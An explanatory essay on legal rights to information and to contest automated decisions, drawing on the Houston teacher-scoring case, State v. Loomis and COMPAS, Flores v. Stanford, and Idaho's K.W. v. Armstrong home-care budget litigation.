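# Access to information and the right to challenge AI decisions: what the cases show across legal regimes

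## What a person needs to know in order to challenge an automated decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or sort people, and either make a decision or advise the person who does. Banks use them on loan applications, landlords on prospective tenants, employers on job candidates and workers, and public agencies on benefit claims and suspected fraud. People who lose out often have a legal way to challenge the decision, such as an appeal, a discrimination claim or a right to a fair hearing. These routes were mostly developed for human decision-makers, who can write down their reasons and answer questions about them. Courts in the United States and Europe have been working out, case by case, whether the routes still work when a person cannot see what information a system held about her or how it reached its result.

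### The steps of a challenge

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines a woman who is refused a loan by an algorithmic system. The lender explains that her credit history is insufficient and her debt-to-income ratio (the share of her income that goes on debt payments) is too high. She knows why she was refused, but she cannot check that the lender read her data correctly, find out whether different data would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

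A person who wants a refusal overturned has to complete several steps and can fail at any of them. The first is learning that an automated system was involved in the decision. A refusal letter need not mention software, and someone who thinks a clerk made the decision will look for a clerk's mistakes.

Next she needs to identify an error or an unlawful ground. Suppose she earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it towards debts, which makes her ratio 30%. The lender's file also contains a $600 monthly payment on a loan that she cleared last year, so the program uses 45%. A copy of the file would let her find the mistake, but she still would not know whether it caused the refusal. It did if the lender refuses everyone above 40%. If the cut-off is 25%, the lender would have refused her even with the correct ratio, and she would need to challenge the cut-off itself.

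A decision can also rest on an unlawful ground even when every figure is correct. Under the US statutes that recognise disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A debt cut-off that excludes far more women than men might be an example. Nobody could discover this disparity from one woman's file, even if the file were complete.

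A person who wants to challenge an automated decision also needs somewhere to bring the challenge. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, partly about a French system for predicting welfare fraud. It distinguishes judicial from non-judicial channels, and individual from collective action. The choice affects what the person can find out. If a bank has refused someone a loan, for example, a judge can order it to produce documents, whereas the bank's own complaints desk will usually show only what the bank is willing to show.

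A person challenging an automated decision has to meet a standard of proof. In a US civil suit, the claimant must usually show that her claim is more likely true than not, which is hard when the other side holds the records. Some laws ease this with a burden shift, which requires the defendant to prove its case once the claimant has shown enough to raise a presumption. Some appeals, by contrast, have no clear criteria, and Stewart points out that this gives reviewers unbounded discretion.

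Last comes the remedy. A credit bureau may admit an error and never update the record, which is Stewart's example of a challenge that succeeds and changes nothing. It helps to keep three kinds of success apart:

- Disclosure is obtaining information: a court orders the lender to hand over its cut-off.
- Invalidation is having the system or policy struck down: a judge forbids the lender to use the cut-off again.
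- Correction is a change in the person's own decision: the lender reassesses her application and grants the loan.

Getting the documents, having a formula struck down and having one's own case corrected are separate outcomes, and one does not guarantee another. A claimant may get the documents and find nothing useful in them. A court may strike down the formula long after she has lost her home. A sympathetic official may fix her case while the program continues to treat everyone else as before.

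### Five kinds of information

"Transparency" could mean any of five things she might want from the lender. The table lists them, with an example of each from her case.

| Kind of information | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | Word that an automated system took part in the decision | A line in the letter naming the scoring program |
| Personal inputs | The data about this person that the system used | Debt payments of $1,800 a month |
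| Reasons | The decision-maker's statement of why the result came out as it did | "Debt-to-income ratio too high" |
| System information | How the system works for everyone, including rules, weights, thresholds, validation studies and source code | A cut-off at 40% |
| Outcome data | The system's results across many people, which allow groups or similar cases to be compared | Approval rates for men and for women |

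Legal writing about "explanations" often fails to distinguish the reasons for a decision from information about the system. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, separate general explanations, which cover how a system typically processes its inputs and how its developers tested it, from specific ones, which cover how a particular output came about. An organisation can give a general explanation before it makes any decisions, but a specific one only afterwards. Several legal commentators consider specific explanations more useful for a challenge. However, they may be wrong, because even the developers of some complex models can offer only a plausible approximation of what produced a result. The stated reasons may therefore differ from the system's actual workings even if nobody is lying.

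In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what information they would want in order to challenge an automated decision. Each read a mock letter in which the city accused them of illegal holiday letting and disclosed that it used an AI system, then a sheet describing the system and the features that had raised their risk score (street code +3.87, anonymous reporter +2.5, and so on). All 21 wanted first to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of weighted features did not satisfy them. One said, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to hear which rule the owner had broken. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, while those who knew more were generally curious but doubted that they could use the information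 in an argument. The exceptions were participants with experience of AI fairness, who could see how to use it. Some participants thought that challenging the system itself would be realistic only as a group, with similar cases to compare.

The interviewees were imagining an accusation, and people facing a real penalty of up to €21,750 might be more interested in random forests. Still, the interviews suggest that the information people want first is often not the information that would expose a faulty system.

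Organisations also resist disclosing system information more than any other kind. Vendors of scoring software frequently claim that their formulas are trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it secret. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) lists broad claims of trade secrecy and confidentiality among the barriers to outside scrutiny, along with technical complexity.

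### Who has to reveal what, and when

The loan applicant has one advantage because US consumer credit law entitles her to information when a lender refuses her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit bureaus and the businesses that use their reports, including many landlords, insurers and employers. A lender or report user that refuses someone or offers her worse terms must send an adverse-action notice. A lender must give its main reasons or offer to supply them, and a business that relied on a credit report must name the bureau so that the person can get her file and dispute mistakes in it. Federal agencies enforce both statutes, and consumers can sue over some violations. Neither statute entitles the applicant to the lender's formula or to other applicants' results.

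Public bodies have further duties. In the US, the constitutional rule of procedural due process requires government to give notice and a fair chance to respond before taking away a protected interest, such as liberty or a benefit to which someone is legally entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court sided with a man whose welfare payments New York City had ended without a full hearing. *Challenging the Machine*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, concludes that notice of government AI decisions must be understandable, and that the ability to contest a decision is therefore a legal requirement across much of government. Many federal programmes add their own notice and hearing rules. The person affected enforces these rules herself, in an agency hearing or in court, but she has no such claim against a private bank. European administrative law also generally requires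 public authorities to give reasons and hear the person concerned. Freedom-of-information requests can provide additional documents, and administrative courts can annul a decision that an authority fails to justify.

Data protection law applies to both companies and public bodies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on her and, if a decision was solely automated, for meaningful information about the logic involved. The organisation normally has a month to answer. She does not need to sue, but she does need to know which organisation to ask. National data protection authorities and the courts enforce the right.

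This right may shrink under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Organisations could charge for or reject a request from someone who "abuses" her access rights for purposes other than protecting her data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study whose researchers fear that employers would use the clause against workers gathering evidence for a dispute. But according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the organisation would still have to show that a request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, although a new recital would lower the proof needed to a "reasonable level". The Commission also wanted to rewrite the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment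 of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence, gives a claimant the most extensive access to information but comes latest. It can extend to source code, validation studies and the results of thousands of other applicants. It binds both public and private parties to the suit, and the judge enforces it. Trade secrecy does not necessarily prevent disclosure, because the judge can issue a protective order that lets named people see confidential material but forbids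 them to share it. Discovery seldom begins in earnest until the claimant has survived a motion to dismiss, and to do that, her complaint must already contain enough facts to make the claim plausible.

A person challenging an automated decision often gets the most useful information last. A credit notice arrives with the decision but contains little. To get her data, she must request it and have some idea of what to look for. She can get the records that would best show whether the system is faulty only after she has made a plausible case that it is. Stewart adds that most disputes over algorithmic decisions take place in administrative appeals, workplaces and online platforms, well before anyone files suit.

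### Whether a challenge depends on an explanation

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process and adapted to the digital age. American proposals at the time focused on governing whole systems in advance, and they wanted to add an individual right. They compare existing procedures along two axes. The first runs from rules, where the legislator sets details such as notice and deadlines in advance, to standards, where the law establishes a right to contest but leaves the details open. The second runs from procedures alone to substantive rights.

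Explanation is central to their view, and they call contesting a decision without one a "meaningless endeavor" (quoted in Metikoš and van Domselaar). A person who does not know how a system profiled her cannot say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds, so she can only ask for the decision to be looked at again. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Mostowy (2020) argues that because the EU's GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, it must also give them an explanation of the individual decision, in addition to one of the system in general. He favours explanations that work somewhat like cross-examination, in which the person can experiment with the facts and see what changes.

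Critics reply that an explanation can leave the affected person no better off. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, observes that the organisation writes the explanation, chooses what goes into it and has a strong interest in avoiding blame, so the explanation may calm people without helping them contest anything. He warns that people can value a considerate procedure even when it has no effect on the outcome, which leaves them open to manipulation. He recommends better access, including models simple enough to explain reliably and more openness to critical outsiders. Stewart, who supports the argument with a count of 168 legal cases, wants affected people to be able to submit altered inputs and see whether the result changes, without access to the model's internals. Dignum, Michael and colleagues, in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, also argue that contesting a decision takes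 more than an explanation.

Experiments have not settled whether explanations prompt people to object. Schmude and colleagues describe one experiment in which explanations made participants feel better informed but did not, on their own, lead them to question the decision process. In another, participants who saw how different facts would have changed the result did challenge the system, because the comparisons exposed its inconsistencies.

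Some challenges need no inside information about the system. In one scenario that homeowners considered in Yurrita and colleagues' interviews, the owner had rented out the property but held a licence. That owner can produce the licence, and how the model works hardly matters. An owner who never rented out the property is in a worse position, because it is difficult to prove that something did not happen. This was the only scenario in which some participants began to question the system itself. A claimant who doesn't know the formula's weights might also argue that an agency had no legal authority to use the program, or that it gave her no hearing.

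Metikoš's claim that an explanation is not enough is compatible with Kaminski and Urban's claim that a challenger needs one. The licence holder's case is harder to reconcile with Kaminski and Urban's claim, unless "explanation" covers something as thin as the bare accusation. A person who won without learning how the system reached its result would count against their claim. Metikoš's worry would gain support from cases where people with sound complaints received explanations but lost because they could not test what the organisation had told them.

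## Secret scores and due process: Houston teachers and a Wisconsin sentence

Houston's public schools gave teachers several explanations of the scores that could be used to dismiss them, but no way to test whether a score was right. In May 2014 seven teachers (later nine) and their union sued the Houston Independent School District. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas issued the main ruling, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, on 4 May 2017. It rejected every claim except the one about access to information, which it allowed to go forward. A year earlier, Wisconsin's highest court had upheld a prison sentence even though the sentencing judge had consulted a score whose formula was equally secret.

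### How Houston scored its teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the district appraised teachers on classroom practice, professional conduct and their students' performance. Student performance counted for half the appraisal until 2014, and for 30% the year after. Where enough test data existed, the district measured student performance with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS.

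A value-added model tries to isolate how much a teacher contributed to her students' progress. Roughly speaking, SAS compared the average growth in her students' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, gave a number called the Teacher Gain Index. The index determined her rating:

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
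|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher's raw score is −3. If the standard error is 1.6, her index is about −1.9 and she rates "below", but if it is 1.4, her index is about −2.1 and she rates "well below", even though her students' results are the same. The teachers' expert similarly said that index values of −1.99 and −2.01 fall in different bands but do not differ in any meaningful way.

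Teachers in the bottom band risked losing their jobs. In 2012 the district added low value-added growth to its official reasons for not renewing a contract. Its board set the cutoff for "ineffective" at −2, and the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the next few years, between a fifth and about a quarter of those teachers left.

### Why nobody in Houston could check a score

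Each teacher received an overview of value-added measurement, a general description of the method and a guide to reading her report. She also got a list of the students linked to her, with the share of their instruction that the system credited to her. The list was of limited use, as it let her spot a student she had never taught.

She could not recompute her score without the test results of all her students, past and present, and of the students across the state with whom SAS compared them. She would also have needed the equations, source code and decision rules, which SAS treated as trade secrets. Testimony from the district's side included this statement about teachers recalculating their scores: "You can try, but you're not going to come up with the same answers." The district neither calculated nor audited the scores, and it turned down the union's requests for the material because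 it did not have it either.

Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that fixing one person's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' scores. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge who decided the case, called this "house-of-cards fragility". If a mistake about one teacher can alter another's score, no teacher can verify her own score without the data behind everybody's. A right to see her own file, such as data protection law provides, would have helped her little.

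The lawsuit did give the teachers' side limited access to the system. *Litigating Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2018), a report on a workshop where the union's lead lawyer spoke, says SAS let the teachers' expert review the system only "under extreme constraints". *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) carries a commentary by another of the teachers' experts, who recalls a dispute over this access in which SAS accused their side of breaching the protective order and the court rejected the complaint.

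The first expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but he still failed to reproduce the scores. His failure was some of the teachers' best evidence, because it showed that even a specialist given access through a lawsuit could not find out whether SAS had miscalculated anyone's score.

### Which claims survived

The usual starting point for procedural due process is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court considered a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. To decide how much process the government owes someone, a court weighs three factors:

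1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will produce a mistaken deprivation, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Supreme Court did not say how much weight each factor carries, so judges have a good deal of discretion in applying the test. Eldridge lost because the Court thought a written procedure, with a full hearing available later, was enough for decisions that rested largely on medical reports.

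A claimant must have a protected interest before a court reaches this test. Hundreds of Houston teachers had contracts that the district could end only for good cause, and the others were protected until their current contracts ran out. The district replied that it had not deprived anyone of a job because of a score alone. Smith found contrary evidence in the record. The union's president had identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without a termination hearing. In any case, the teachers sought an injunction and no damages, so a realistic threat to their jobs was enough.

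Smith quoted only the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of error, and did not analyze the other two. He relied more on decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Texas district courts. One requires a school to tell a teacher the cause of her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. Another, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could cross-examine its director. But the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not run their own test, and the appeals court held that this made their hearings unfair.

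The teachers argued that they were in the same position, and Smith agreed. If anything, he thought their case was stronger, because drug testing is routine, while academics were still arguing about value-added scores. The district objected that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point", but a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The district also said that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer was free to disregard. Smith did not believe that any hearing officer would disregard it, given the district's targets for removing low scorers.

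The teachers lost their other claims. Their substantive due process claim was that the scores were so biased and volatile that using them was irrational. For a claim like this, a court asks only whether a policy is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and governments nearly always pass that test. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith ruled that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also rejected a claim that the system was unconstitutionally vague, because teachers knew that a low score could lead to dismissal and had a general account of how the scoring worked. Finally, he rejected an equal protection claim about an alleged policy of making supervisors adjust their classroom ratings to match the scores, because he could not see how this classified people.

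The district could lawfully use a poor measure of teaching, but perhaps not a secret one, because of how Smith defined accuracy. For the procedural claim, a score was accurate if SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question, on which judges defer heavily to elected officials.

### Dropping the policy and keeping the secret

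The district's lawyers argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to "put SAS out of business" by exposing its trade secrets. Smith accepted this but added that SAS's trade secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with minimum due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy ..."

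This remedy solves the trade secret problem neatly, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the school district, which had chosen to use EVAAS, and SAS was not a defendant. The district could look for a vendor willing to disclose its calculations, or it could stop using scores to dismiss people. The remedy also has a practical advantage over disclosure to one expert under a protective order, which would not help the next teacher who receives a low score and has to defend herself at a hearing without that expert.

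Smith refused the district's request for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on the procedural claim. The claim could then go to trial, but the two sides settled that October before it did. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas therefore made a persuasive argument for invalidation but never ordered it.

Under the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" value-added scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees (Education Week, 2017). According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from AFT, the national teachers' union, the district cannot use a score to terminate a teacher as long as she is unable to independently test or challenge it. The district also agreed to set up a panel, including teachers, to advise on appraisals. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the teachers mainly gained protection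 against the system's return.

The press release mentions no reinstatements and no recalculated scores. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning sixth-grade teacher whom EVAAS had rated ineffective. He was delighted with the settlement, but he did not learn from it whether SAS had calculated his score correctly. In the home-care cases from Idaho and Arkansas, by contrast, disclosing the formulas exposed errors. Overturning a policy protects people from future mistakes but does not reveal past ones, so it may do little for a teacher who has already resigned.

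### What Eric Loomis could see

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and prosecutors dropped the rest on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

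The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, a program from Northpointe, compares a person's history with data on other offenders and scores the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis rated as high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent). The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

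Loomis could see his scores and the answers COMPAS had used for 21 questions about his criminal history, such as 12 previous arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Northpointe explained in a guide that the scores depended largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as substance abuse. It treated the weights and the method for turning answers into scores as trade secrets and did not disclose them.

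Neither the parties nor the court knew how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State believed that it only compared men with other men, and neither could prove it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of gender without finding out who was right, reasoning that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not verify a score without knowing how Northpointe had produced it. He cited earlier cases in which judges had used background reports that defendants had no chance to read. The court answered that Loomis had the same report as the judge, could check the questions and answers, and could argue that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

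The trouble with this answer is that a score can be wrong even if every input is right. If all 21 answers about Loomis were correct, he could still argue that he was less dangerous than the bar charts implied, but he could not show where the program had gone wrong. Metikoš, in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, notes that developers make assumptions about which facts matter in analysing a person, and that these assumptions can also be challenged. Checking the answers does not test those assumptions or reveal who is in the comparison group. A defence expert testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The sample was national, and nobody had yet completed a study of whether the scores worked in Wisconsin.

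### Warnings in place of access

The court seems to have found some of this persuasive, because it attached conditions to its approval. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

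Every background report that includes COMPAS scores must now warn judges in writing that Northpointe keeps the weighting of factors secret, that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a high-risk individual, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The report must also state that no study validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's population has yet been completed, and that the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

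Warnings are a weak substitute for access. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low, or by how much. She can only ignore the score or guess how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's dissent.

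Loomis got neither the formula nor a new sentencing hearing. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Only later defendants stood to benefit, because their judges would at least read the warnings.

### Why the two cases came out differently

The obvious explanation is that Houston relied more heavily on its scores. In a footnote, Smith described the score in *Loomis* as a "non-determinative factor". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack had made the same distinction in her own opinion in *Loomis*, writing that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

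The distinction is sensible, but applying it depends on evidence of how much the decision-maker relied on the score. Houston's reliance was documented in its targets, policies and dismissal letters. In Wisconsin, the crucial evidence was the sentencing judge's account of his reasoning, which he gave after Loomis had challenged the sentence. At the original hearing, he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. He may well have been right that it made no difference, but people are not very good at knowing what influenced them. Another danger is that institutions will learn to describe every score as one factor among many. Houston tried this and failed because its own documents contradicted it, but an employer that put less in writing might succeed.

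The interests at stake do not explain the difference. Six years in prison is a graver loss than a teaching job, so under the first *Mathews* factor Loomis should have received more protection than the teachers. The Wisconsin justices relied on a narrower line of cases about accurate information at sentencing instead of applying the three-factor test. Judges have wide discretion at sentencing, and the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply.

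Loomis could read the answers about his criminal record, while the teachers could not see most of the test results behind their ratings. But neither he nor they could check the calculation, and the deciding issue in *Banks* was the ability to repeat the test. The air traffic controllers in that case knew in general how the laboratory worked and could question its director, which is more than Loomis could do with Northpointe. Wisconsin's courts do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Banks*, but if they had, it is hard to see how access to 21 answers would have been enough.

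Loomis might have lost anyway, because he wanted a court to reopen a sentence that the judge said he would impose again. His lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The teachers wanted to stop a practice, so they did not need to show that a secret score had changed the result for any one of them.

### The same formula in a later lawsuit

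The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, so his case remains precedent in Wisconsin. Smith's ruling came from a trial court and binds no other judge. Neither decision settled whether a litigant could force Northpointe to hand over its formula. That question came up in New York, where people serving life sentences for crimes committed as juveniles sued the parole board in 2018. State rules require the board to consider COMPAS scores and to explain any departure from them. The plaintiffs alleged that the program sometimes counted youth against them.

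In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe in February to produce its comparison-group data and the statistical models behind two of its risk scales. Northpointe then tried to keep the material from the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who had said publicly that the company should go out of business. The judge let her see it. Northpointe's earlier documents had confirmed that age affected the scores but not how much, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could not interpret the models without her help. A protective order and the threat of sanctions were enough to protect the company's secrets.

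*Flores* suggests that there was a third option in Houston besides exposing the vendor's secrets or dropping the policy. A court can order disclosure to a handful of lawyers and an expert. But the *Flores* plaintiffs waited about three years for that order, and they are not allowed to see the models themselves or discuss them with their own lawyers. The models may also explain less about their cases than they hope, because seven of the eight named plaintiffs had favourable COMPAS scores when the board refused them parole. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* page still listed the case as ongoing in June 2026.

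## Home-care cuts in Idaho and Arkansas: errors found once the formula was disclosed

Idaho's health department also refused at first to show people the formula it used to make decisions about them. It called the formula a state "trade secret", according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, although it had built the formula itself and had no vendor to protect. The people affected obtained the formula and evidence about the data behind it through *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal lawsuit that began in 2012. Much of the data turned out to be unusable.

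### How Idaho set a budget

The plaintiffs are adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for care in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for their support. The case is named after K.W., who was a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy. His doctors had determined that he needed monitoring and help around the clock, according to the *Class Action Complaint* from the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties organisation that represented the plaintiffs.

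The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the budgets worked. An assessor visited each participant once a year, spoke to a guardian or relative and filled in a form of about six pages. For example, the choices for using the toilet were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a computer, where the department's software assigned a dollar amount to each one.

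The calculation used only addition and subtraction. The software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adjusted it for each answer on the form. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. It continued through the rest of the form to reach her budget for the year, which the cost of her services could not exceed.

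In July 2011 the department changed the formula's constant, variables and weights, and many budgets fell, some by as much as 40%. The notices gave the new amount but did not explain why it was lower, according to a case summary on the legal research site Midpage (2015). Someone whose needs had not changed might reasonably have blamed the assessor rather than the new formula.

The formula was disclosed in stages. After the court blocked the cuts, the two sides agreed to an injunction that restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their earlier levels. Before reducing them again, the department had to send court-approved notices and let people copy specified documents behind the calculations. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned officials under oath and hired an expert to examine the tool. Later, a partial settlement gave participants and the public a right to inspect and copy the department's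 budget-setting methods, models and tools.

### The records behind the formula

K.C. could not have judged whether the $3,190.68 deduction for her age was correct from the figure alone. Someone had to examine the records the department had used to calculate it.

The department began with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were obviously wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Others were incomplete or implausible, including one that listed a budget of $24 million for one participant. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original set. The department did not find out at the time why the other 265 had failed, but a later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data.

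The department argued that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 can be large enough if the missing records are a random selection, but these were not. The department's analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. If support costs more or less in that region than elsewhere, the formula would reflect those costs poorly. Judge B. Lynn Winmill concluded more broadly that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to a lack of quality control.

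The department's staff provided better evidence of inadequate budgets than the bad data, which do not prove that any particular budget was wrong. One manager estimated that about 15% of participants had a calculated budget that might need raising, and the analyst put the share with inadequate budgets at up to 10%. The department had never checked how many people received too little. It knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and the manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the lawsuit. The department pointed out in its defence that the average participant used less than her full budget, but Winmill replied that hundreds of people could still have too little.

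Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, violating due process. Unlike the judge in Houston, he evaluated the method itself, which he could hardly have done without the department's records and testimony. He did not say how to fix the tool, because the two sides' experts disagreed, and told the parties to work out a plan.

### Individual appeals and the class action

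Until it abolished the process, the department offered "reconsideration", in which a person reviewed the software's figure. The department raised 62% of the budgets reviewed this way. The people who went through reconsideration may have had unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't show that 62% of all budgets were too low. But it suggests that people could win without seeing how the formula worked, as long as the reviewer was free to reassess their needs.

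The appeals that remained were much harder to win. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. The department did not explain its denials. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget.

People also had trouble proving that an assessor had made a mistake. The budgets depended partly on scores that assessors copied by hand from many pages of a commercial assessment booklet onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them, and the department barred the booklet from hearings because its publisher feared losing sales. Winmill held that this ban violated due process. He suggested that a protective order and access to the scoring pages alone would address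 most of the publisher's concerns.

Many participants would have needed help even with better documents. In 2015, 859 of them had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. When asked how the department made sure that people without family or a willing helper could appeal, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." Winmill therefore ordered the department to plan how it would find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut. The department also had to submit plans for access to the booklet, a definition of "health and safety", and a better tool with regular testing.

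The class action achieved far more than individual appeals could have. Winmill extended the injunction to all participants and applicants, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The National Law Review reports that the injunction restored about $30 million a year and that the later settlement covered about 4,000 people. Spread evenly, that is roughly $7,500 a year each. Winmill awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for the first four years, which was small compared with what the class gained but far more than any one participant could sensibly have spent.

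Before Winmill ruled on the tool, the injunction restored the money because the notices gave no proper reasons. When he awarded the fees, he said that understanding the tool had been crucial to the plaintiffs' arguments throughout. But the errors in the data mattered most to what happened next, because they meant that better notices would not be enough.

### A replacement with a secret manual

Winmill approved a settlement in January 2017. The department agreed to replace the tool, with a target of 24 months. Until then, participants could keep their earlier budgets if those were higher. The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

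In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for participants to have access to the manual that told assessors how to score people. The association refused, even though it sold the manual on its website. The department argued that participants did not need it. The department's proposed notice would list every item in the assessment, the person's rating on each and the scoring key, which is more information than the teachers in Houston or Eric Loomis received.

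Magistrate Judge Candy Dale rejected this argument in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Only the manual set out what assessors should consider when rating an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, participants could see their ratings but could not show that an assessor had departed from the instructions. Dale did not require the department to give everyone a copy, but she encouraged the parties to agree on limited access for people facing cuts, or to provide independent assessors who could consult the manual and testify. However, the association would not let participants have the manual "under any circumstances", and it had already declined to renew its contract.

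The plaintiffs had won on disclosure but lost the replacement tool. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill found the department in contempt for failing to introduce a new tool by June 2022, the deadline he had set. He faulted it for postponing the launch without asking the court when a pandemic funding law made the launch more complicated. He did not blame it for choosing an assessment with a secret manual. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had reviewed the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual. Winmill ordered the department to pay for a year of the plaintiffs' monitoring work.

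In September 2025 the department was considering three other assessments, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, a briefing from January 2026, describes the department as back at "square one". Until the department has a new system, each person's budget stays at its highest level since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

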